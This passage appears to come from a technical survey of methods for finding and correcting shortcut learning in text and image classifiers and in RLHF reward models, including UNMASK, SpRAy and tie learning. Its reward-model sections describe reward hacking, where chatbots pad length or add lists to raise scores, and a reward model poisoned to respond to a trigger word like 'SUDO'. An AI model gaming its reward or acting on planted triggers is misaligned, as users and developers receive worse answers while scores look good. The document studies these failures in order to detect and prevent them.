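Developers may not always need a sparse autoencoder. Peng and colleagues note that several research groups have generated descriptions of a model's own neurons, which don't depend on an autoencoder's random starting weights. But they also say that descriptions fit an autoencoder's features much more closely than they fit neurons, and Marks, Rager and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. If people could interpret neurons well enough to distinguish gender from profession, one of the main objections to searching a model for shortcuts would be removed, though someone would still have to judge which neurons are irrelevant.

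## Describing shortcuts automatically and testing whether the model uses them

A developer can write descriptions of possible shortcuts and test whether the model depends on them, instead of finding features with a sparse autoencoder and then working out what each one means. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this process for text classifiers, from proposing the descriptions to retraining the model.

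The main experiment used sentence pairs from MultiNLI. Negation words are a known shortcut to the answer "contradiction" in this dataset, so the researchers could check whether their method found it. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models fine-tuned for the task.

### One rule from proposal to retraining

UNMASK has four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false.
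2. Statistical tests keep the rules that predict a label on one part of the data and again on a part held back for checking.
3. GPT-4o edits examples so that a rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. If the classifier's prediction changes, it was relying on the pattern.
4. The rules that pass divide the training data into groups for retraining.

GPT-4o produced 625 proposals from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the second stage selected ten. One of the ten returns true if the second sentence contains any of 21 words, including "never", "no", "not" and "don't". The code is crude because it splits the sentence at spaces, so it misses "nothing" when a full stop follows directly. But it takes almost no compute to run on the whole dataset and always gives the same answer.

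The negation rule is true for 31.6% of contradictions and, working back from the published figures, about 14% of other pairs. UNMASK measures the strength of this link by the *odds ratio*:

$$\frac{0.316 / 0.684}{0.14 / 0.86} \approx 2.8$$

The published value is 2.86, and the minimum for keeping a rule is 1.5.

The third stage begins with a quick check on real examples. For negation words, it tests whether the classifier answers "contradiction" unusually often on pairs that contain one but aren't contradictions. All ten rules passed this check for both classifiers. The stage then uses the edits for a *counterfactual test*, which compares the classifier's answers with and without the pattern. In one example, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas, and the second denies this because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o rewrote the denial with "cannot"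 and "unknown", so the sentences still contradict each other but the second no longer contains any of the 21 words. Code confirms that the words are gone, and another language model checks the relationship between the sentences without seeing the label.

For the negation rule, the effect of each edit is

$$\Delta p = p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{original pair})$$

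The model counts as using a rule if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than 3 percentage points. Across 421 edited pairs, the probability BERT assigned to "contradiction" fell by an average of 7.9 points.

In the temple example, the test could underestimate the classifier's reliance on negation, because "cannot" is also a negation and a classifier that responds to negation in general could still respond to it. The test could also overestimate reliance on a rule, because UNMASK removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same example, so part of one rule's apparent effect may come from another. When a person checked 100 of the edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

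### Why a correlation doesn't prove use

A pattern can predict the label in the training data without the model using it. The table shows five of the ten rules and the average change in the probability BERT gives to the label each rule predicts.

| Rule | Predicted answer | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
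| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

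BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. The two classifiers had the same training data, so no statistic calculated from the data alone could have predicted the difference. The difference is clearest for the fourth rule, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed when the pattern was removed.

The last rule, which Ravuru and Srivastava also cite, is less convincing evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee use. BERT's average drop was almost as large as for the negation rule, but with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size, by their own calculation. It is safer to treat this rule as undecided.

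On two sets of film reviews, the statistical stage selected rules such as "contains 'stupid' or 'terrible'", which strongly predict a negative review. Thirteen of these rules applied to enough examples for a counterfactual test, and BERT used none of them. An edit can remove "terrible" but must keep the review negative, so a model that judges the whole review should give the same answer.

A positive result shows that the model depends on a pattern, but not that the designers would object to it. On the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments, one of UNMASK's ten rules detects insults such as "idiot". Removing these insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points in one training run, the largest effect of any rule. BERT may rely too heavily on these words, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, and few developers would want a model to ignore them. To screen out such patterns,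 UNMASK only instructs GPT-4o to propose ones that are irrelevant to the task, whereas SHIFT has a person judge each feature before switching it off.

### Retraining with the discovered rules

The negation rule divides MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the rule's result (true or false) and the three answers. UNMASK takes an equal number of examples from each group, does the same for every other rule that passed, and combines the results. Ravuru and Srivastava then compared several ways of using the groups.

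One method that worked well for BERT was a weighted *product of experts*. A small model takes as input only which rules are true, and training combines its predictions with the classifier's. Relearning the rules then helps the classifier little, and extra weight on rare combinations of rule and answer pushes it further towards other evidence. For pairs that contain a negation word but are neither contradictory nor entailed, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.2%, though the test set has only 87 such pairs.

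The same method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and this 12.58-point gain was the largest of any method tested. HANS tests whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another just because they share words. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.08 points. BERT's improvement varied across training runs. On one group of HANS pairs in which the sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

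On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer worked best, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic rules did at least as well. The rules included words for six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset, but not for men or women. On MultiNLI, the same last-layer retraining made BERT much worse, lowering its accuracy on the 87 negation pairs to 37.9%.

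Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. The rules they found included known length and format patterns. For example, in one part of the data, answers with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points were more likely to be rejected. A reward model could learn these patterns from such data, but Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model to see whether it had.

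UNMASK needs training examples where a rule is true but the label is different, because the quick check in the third stage uses them and the balanced groups have to include them. With its usual settings, UNMASK also discards any rule that is true for more than 90% of a class, because such a rule may be part of the class's definition. The background in Waterbirds matches 95% of each class, so a shortcut that strong would fail the second stage even if someone could write it as a rule.

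### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A line of code that recognises a lake in a photograph is hard to write. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a three-step method that instead looks for groups of images that a classifier handles in the same way.

1. For each image, calculate a *relevance map*, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the classifier's answer.
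2. Cluster the maps by similarity.
3. Have a person look at each cluster and work out what the classifier is using.

GEORGE also clusters images, but it uses all the information in a network's last hidden layer, whether or not it affected the answer.

The maps come from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, the relevance of unit $i$ is

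$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

A unit with relevance 2 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score. The clustering step links each map to similar ones, then groups maps that have strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its maps for horses formed four clusters. The classifier used the horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two, which differed only in whether the pictures were upright or wide, it used a source tag, a line of text near the edge of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tag before. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier could no longer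 recognise those pictures as horses, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The output of a neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs hardly changed when the tag was removed. As with BERT and RoBERTa, a shortcut in the training data affected one model and not another. But the network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye, and found it only through the clusters.

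### How SpRAy performed in a harder test

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could supply the group labels that correction methods need. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on five image datasets, each with one known shortcut:

- **Squares:** artificial images where the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
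- **Smiles:** CelebA faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling people.
- **Blond hair:** CelebA faces with gender as the shortcut.
- **Tumours:** breast tissue from two hospitals whose images have different colour tints.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the shortcut.

Every dataset except the follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched 98% of each class, which left 8 exceptions per class for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, only one class was short of exceptions. The table shows how well SpRAy identified the exceptions in the symmetric versions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

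| Dataset | Real exceptions | Images SpRAy labelled as exceptions | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Smiles | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Tumours, cancer class only | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Blond hair | 20 | No usable labels | – |

For healthy tissue in the tumour dataset, SpRAy gave no usable labels either. (The study's text also lists the symmetric smiles among the failures, but its tables show that the asymmetric version failed.)

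Even the successful cases took a lot of human work. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would get the same results.

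Some of SpRAy's failures are more interesting to a developer who doesn't know the shortcut. In the tumour images, it grouped a few pictures that had a black bar across them, and the bar happened to appear only in the healthy class. In the blond-hair images, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted both groupings as errors because they had no labels to check them against, but either feature could be a real shortcut that nobody had planned.

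### Choosing a model with two exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender then corrected the networks with several methods, giving those that need group labels either the true ones or SpRAy's. RR-ClArC uses the labels to find a direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, and penalises the network for responding to changes along it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to change the network's answer. If a teacher says that the picture's true class hasn't changed, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

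The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies on test images. Where there are two figures, the first is for true labels and the second is for SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 79.6% / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 92.4% / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% | 79.6% |
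| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 79.8% / 68.8% | 83.9% |

When the other methods were given true labels, CFKD had the best average on six of the nine dataset versions. It creates new exceptions, so it can also work when the training data contain none, as its developers had shown earlier. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with an unknown shortcut wouldn't have, so a human expert would have to take its place. CFKD also didn't improve results on the asymmetric tumour images, and the researchers couldn't tell why because they lacked the medical knowledge to judge the edited images. Bender helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

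RR-ClArC did better on the symmetric squares with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Delzer and Bender attribute this to how they chose the final model. They compared many settings by average group accuracy on the validation images, where a group of two exceptions can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each exception right, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right in the symmetric version, so about six out of 100 such models would do so.

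Wrong labels make this worse. On the smiles, the RR-ClArC model chosen with SpRAy's labels scored 57.0%, but another of the top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the best model chosen with true labels. The correction had worked for that candidate, but mislabelled validation images kept it from being chosen. On the follicles, validation scores based on SpRAy's labels had no meaningful relationship to test accuracy. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to choose from and therefore fewer chances to pick a model that had scored well in validation by luck.

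### Describing images in words

Recent vision methods use language models to do for images what UNMASK does for text. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) has a model list keywords for every training image, such as "tie" or "glasses". For each class, it excludes the class name, keeps the keywords that make the class more likely, and chooses the one that has the highest mutual information with the class. In a set of faces where most young people are women, this picks out "woman" for the class "young". An image editor then turns young women into young men and old women to create the missing exceptions. Seo and colleagues report strong results even when the original data contain no such exceptions.

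Their detection step doesn't involve the classifier, so it can't show whether the model uses the keyword. It also has trouble separating shortcuts from intended features. If every waterbird in a dataset has webbed feet and appears on water, and no landbird does either, "webbed feet" and "water" have the same mutual information with the class, so the method could edit out the feet, which are an intended feature.

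In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study how a model ranks images for a search term. They caption every image, extract the things mentioned, and compare how often each appears in the top results and in the whole collection. When one model searched a set of faces for "person", the share of images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher in the top results than overall. In a second set of faces, the difference was 16.8 points. This comparison shows what is associated with a high ranking, but something else in those images could be the cause.

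The captions don't have to be accurate. If the captioner mentions a smile in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that have one and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

$$\text{observed difference} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{true difference}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10 points in the same direction. This assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in the top results as elsewhere. If the captioner never mentions a feature, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and the method can't detect any difference in that feature.

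Every method that describes shortcuts has a similar limit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) searches for two-word phrases that predict a label, which can't capture a difference in sentence length. UNMASK can express length but not topic or writing style. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) has GPT-4o name the likely shortcut behind a vision-language model's mistake, so it works only when the model makes a mistake and GPT-4o can recognise the shortcut. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) avoids words by searching for directions inside a trained vision model, using only class labels. Suppressing the top-ranked directions raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On CelebA, though, the directions only partly matched gender, so a person still has to work out what else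 they represent.

The limit also makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate rules passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether those answers contain no shortcut or only shortcuts that their rules can't express.

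## Unidentified shortcuts in reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model learns from these choices how to score answers, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answers can raise the score, even if the raters never cared about it.

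For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the usual loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. The model's estimate of the probability that raters prefer $y^+$ is $\sigma$ of the difference. Only differences within a pair count, so the data give no direct information about a feature that never differs between the two answers.

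### How a weak preference for length grows

Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time and is typically 20 words longer. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the scores differ by

$$\ln \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

If the reward model's score rises linearly with length, each extra word adds 0.01 points. This hardly matters on the preference data, where a 20-word difference adds only 0.2 points and changes which answer the model prefers only when the two are nearly tied.

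But the chatbot can write 500 extra words, which add 5 points to the answer's score. Suppose this padding makes the answer so much worse that raters would choose the short version 98% of the time, a difference of about 4 points. The padded answer still scores 1 point higher, so the reward model predicts that raters would prefer it 73% of the time.

In an image classifier, such a weak shortcut would do little harm, because nobody chooses the test images for their effect on it. In RLHF, training favours whatever raises the score, including the reward model's errors. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*. Developers usually limit it by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting version:

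$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $\pi_0$ is its starting version, and KL measures how far apart their answers are. A large $\lambda$ discourages 600-word answers, but also the improvements developers want.

### Why mistakes are a poor guide in preference data

Preference data often contain exceptions to a shortcut. In the length example, the shorter answer wins 45% of the time. A developer could therefore train a first reward model, collect the comparisons it gets wrong, and add copies of them to the training data for a second model, as Just Train Twice does with images. Little or no published work seems to try this on preference data, or to infer hidden groups in them. The closest is *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which aims to do well on the worst-performing group but uses comparisons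 already labelled by group.

Noise in the raters' choices is one likely obstacle. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 three-billion-parameter reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons, the models agreed with the raters 71.4% of the time on average. Some of the disagreements may be cases where a shortcut fails, but many will be close calls or careless choices, and a list of errors would mix them together. Just Train Twice already performed poorly on Waterbirds when some labels were wrong.

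### Averaging several reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know whether an ensemble would be harder to exploit than a single reward model. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data to produce 25 reward models. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose differently more than half the time. This is another case of underspecification, because the preference data don't determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers.

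The researchers then used the average score of five reward models to choose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a typical single model, 87.3% with five models that had the same pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting their standard deviation from the average, made little difference.

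The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, to judge the answers. The ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking. In RLHF, the answers got worse as the model being trained moved further from its starting point.

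They also looked for specific changes in the answers when RLHF used the average score of five differently pretrained models.

| Training goal | Change during RLHF | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | Answers with lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had lists |
| Good summaries | Length doubled, as did the amount copied from the post | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more |
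| Factually consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | No preference data used |

The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes, because its members all scored them as improvements. The lists are especially worrying for anyone searching for an unknown shortcut. A simple count would not have revealed a problem, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

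Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between models. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average of $K$ models has variance

$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

If the errors of different reward models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 68% of its original value, and averaging a hundred only reduces it to 60.4%. If every model adds 0.01 points per word, so does the average. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are unlike the training data, so agreement between the models is not evidence that the score is right.

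Later work clarifies when averaging helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from training on those scores carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging brings the scores closer to the true reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the case where the judges' errors are correlated, and notes that adding similar judges provides less information than the number of added votes suggests.

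Using models from different developers hasn't solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with the average judgement of four models as its reward. The four were the model itself and three others from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

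Researchers have also reduced the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network, and others that average the models' weights into a single model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a set of possible reward functions and trains the policy against that set. Each function must be sufficiently correlated with the true one, and someone has to choose the minimum correlation.

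Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seeds of their models, whereas DivDis and D-BAT train models to disagree. Those two methods need unlabelled target data, which RLHF produces in large amounts as the chatbot writes new answers. A person would still have to judge the answers on which the reward models disagreed.

### Finding shortcuts in the preference data

A developer can also look for shortcuts before training a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying a sparse autoencoder to the preference data instead of a model's activations.

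1. Turn both answers in each pair into lists of numbers with a text-embedding model, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs where it is strong. Then check the description on 300 other pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature affects the raters' choices, allowing for length:

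$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between answers A and B, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of interest.

The researchers applied this to seven preference datasets. With an average of four active features per pair, they could predict the raters' choices with about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features chosen at random.

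Some of the preferences would probably surprise a developer. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, even in answers to questions about the environment. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, answers that expressed uncertainty or avoided the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. A model could learn to give confident answers when it should express uncertainty.

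The clearest test used data from LMArena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest examples were correct refusals of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly. Unlike UNMASK's search of preference data, this experiment involved training a reward model, and it shows that changing the labels for one discovered feature changes what the model learns.

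This result is stronger evidence than most in this field because nobody planted the preference. Other researchers had already noticed that training on LMArena data made models less safe, but the autoencoder identified which comparisons were responsible. A person still had to decide that the voters' preference was a fault. Voters also preferred formatted answers, which raised the chance of winning by 19 points, and people might reasonably disagree about whether that is a fault.

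The regression can also reveal preferences that a simple count misses. Movva and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred structured formatting across datasets, after controlling for length. This may help explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists became more common even though they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

However, the method has difficulty detecting whether answers are true, because text embeddings are unlikely to record this. The researchers therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The method could show that raters like confident answers, but probably not that those answers were wrong. The features also leave about a third of the reward model's predictive advantage unexplained, and a shortcut could account for part of it.

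### Correcting a reward model's unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the reward model itself. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and changed the wording, without changing which answer was better, until the model preferred the wrong one. They did this in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o reworded the parts of each answer that most affected its score.
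- **Added phrase:** the better answer got a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one a statement that it was helpful and safe.
- **Trigger:** a meaningless word, such as "SUDO", appeared in the prompt. This test used a model trained on deliberately poisoned data to respond to such words.

A small classifier then learned to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For a Llama-based reward model with eight billion parameters, it detected paraphrases with 94.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, but only 50.9%, close to chance, using the original activations.

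The researchers tried two corrections. The first finds the features that become more active in altered answers and suppresses them. The second learns a weight for every feature and uses the weighted sum to adjust the score. The table shows how often each correction restored the right preference on altered pairs from a harmlessness dataset. The rate without correction is zero because the researchers kept only alterations that had made the model prefer the wrong answer.

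| Reward model and alteration | Suppressing directions in the original activations | Suppressing autoencoder features | Learned adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, paraphrase | 8.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 8B, added phrase | 10.3% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 4B, paraphrase | 28.6% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 4B, added phrase | 40.8% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger | 0.8% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

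In the paraphrase test, suppressing features lowered the Qwen model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while the learned adjustment left the score unchanged.

Both corrections need examples of the alteration they are meant to fix, and the first also needs the matching originals. The researchers chose the types of alteration, so they were not looking for an unknown shortcut. The paraphrases come closest to one, because nobody decided in advance which words would fool the model. They were also the hardest to correct in the Llama and Qwen models, where neither method restored half of the preferences.

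### Training on ties

Another approach is to teach the model that a feature doesn't matter. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add *ties* to the preference data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in possible shortcuts, and each answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by $m$, the average loss is

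$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is lowest when $m$ is zero. In the length example, a reward model that gives a padded copy 5 extra points has a loss of 2.51 on that pair, compared with 0.69 if it scores both versions equally. No number of ordinary comparisons provides this correction if the shortcut correlates with the raters' choices or with the features they care about.

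Some ties are much more useful than others. If the model already scores both answers equally, training on the pair changes nothing. The researchers therefore train a model on the original comparisons, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep those with the largest differences. In a simplified model, the expected reduction in reliance on shortcuts is proportional to

$$m \tanh\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

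By this measure, a tie with a 5-point difference is worth about 250 times as much as one with a 0.2-point difference. The calculation holds for small adjustments, so the researchers also tested the method with ordinary training.

The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score depends on how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the starting model. In one task, a language model with one billion parameters chose between two hotels. The right choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the building's age, also predicted it in training. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed the patterns for the seven hotel details and the emojis.

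| Training data | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| With 500 randomly chosen ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| With the 500 ties that had the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The selection step works without identifying the shortcut, but making the ties requires a way to change possible shortcuts without changing quality. Moya and colleagues replaced all seven irrelevant details in the hotel task and deleted the emojis in the other task. They had planted both shortcuts, so they knew exactly what to change. In the hotel task, a developer wouldn't have to know which of the seven details the model was using, only that none of them should matter. They leave open how to make reliable ties from ordinary preference data.

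### Features that all raters share

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask whether differences between raters could reveal which features are shortcuts. Suppose one rater's choices depend on accuracy, relevance and length, and another's on accuracy, relevance and tone. A reward model restricted to the features they share, accuracy and relevance, would ignore length and tone.

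They prove that the shared features can in principle be recovered without anyone naming the shortcuts. The recovered version may be scrambled, but it contains the same information. The proof assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of underlying features, and that the raters and answers are varied enough. For the shared features to be the intended ones, two more conditions must hold:

1. Every rater uses all the intended features.
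2. No shortcut affects every rater.

The second condition requires at least one rater who is indifferent to the shortcut, so disagreement among raters isn't enough. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of raters in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, while the majority preferred lists, but both groups were influenced by formatting. If a confident tone impresses every rater, the method will treat it as an intended feature.

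Ng and colleagues tested only a second version of the theory, in which the developer has a label or measurement for the shortcut. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to many of the preferred answers in training, then varied how well the phrase predicted the correct answer. Their reward model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. In another, product reviews that mentioned colour were always positive in training and those that mentioned size were always negative. The lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31%. The researchers had planted both shortcuts and gave the method a label or measurement for each, so these results don't show that it can remove an unknown one.

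### Adapting to unlabelled answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled answers from the setting where the reward model will be used. Their method, DIAL, trains one network with two outputs. The first is the usual score, which the network learns from labelled source comparisons. The second, called the critic, tries to tell source answers from target answers, and the network learns representations that make this difficult. In outline, the network minimises

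$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}(\text{source}) + W_1(\text{source},\, \text{target})$$

where $W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, an optimal-transport measure of how far apart the two collections of representations are. The idea is that a score based on what the two settings have in common should work in both.

Most of their tests measured transfer to new data without looking for a particular shortcut. Average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0% with ten labelled comparisons from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled examples. It rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English comparisons to Korean, Thai and Chinese ones.

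One test included a planted shortcut. The model had to find the odd one out among five foods, and in the labelled examples the other four always came from the same category, such as fruit. "Choose whatever isn't fruit" was therefore always right in training but failed on other categories. An ordinary reward model often did no better than guessing on the new categories, while DIAL usually learned the intended rule. Using DIAL didn't require knowing the shortcut, but the researchers had chosen target data that exposed it.

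DIAL can also fail on this task, as Wu and Choudhury acknowledge. Suppose the labelled source examples each contain one vegetable among fruit, and the unlabelled target examples each contain one fruit among vegetables. The network can match the two sets of representations while still learning "not fruit", which is wrong on every target example. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the original texts, whereas training reduces the distance between the network's representations of them. They suggest using more varied target data.

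They also used DIAL during RLHF, on prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. After each round of training, they adapted the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers without new ratings. The chatbot improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They didn't examine whether this weakened any particular shortcut.

Training the reward model's network to make the chatbot's answers and the rated answers look more alike could, in principle, weaken a shortcut that the chatbot has begun to exploit. If half of the chatbot's answers contain lists, compared with 8% of the rated answers, the network can reduce the difference by discarding information about lists. But if the chatbot's answers have become more accurate than the rated ones, the same training could make the network discard information about accuracy.

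## Wrong goals, tampered measurements and failures absent from the training data

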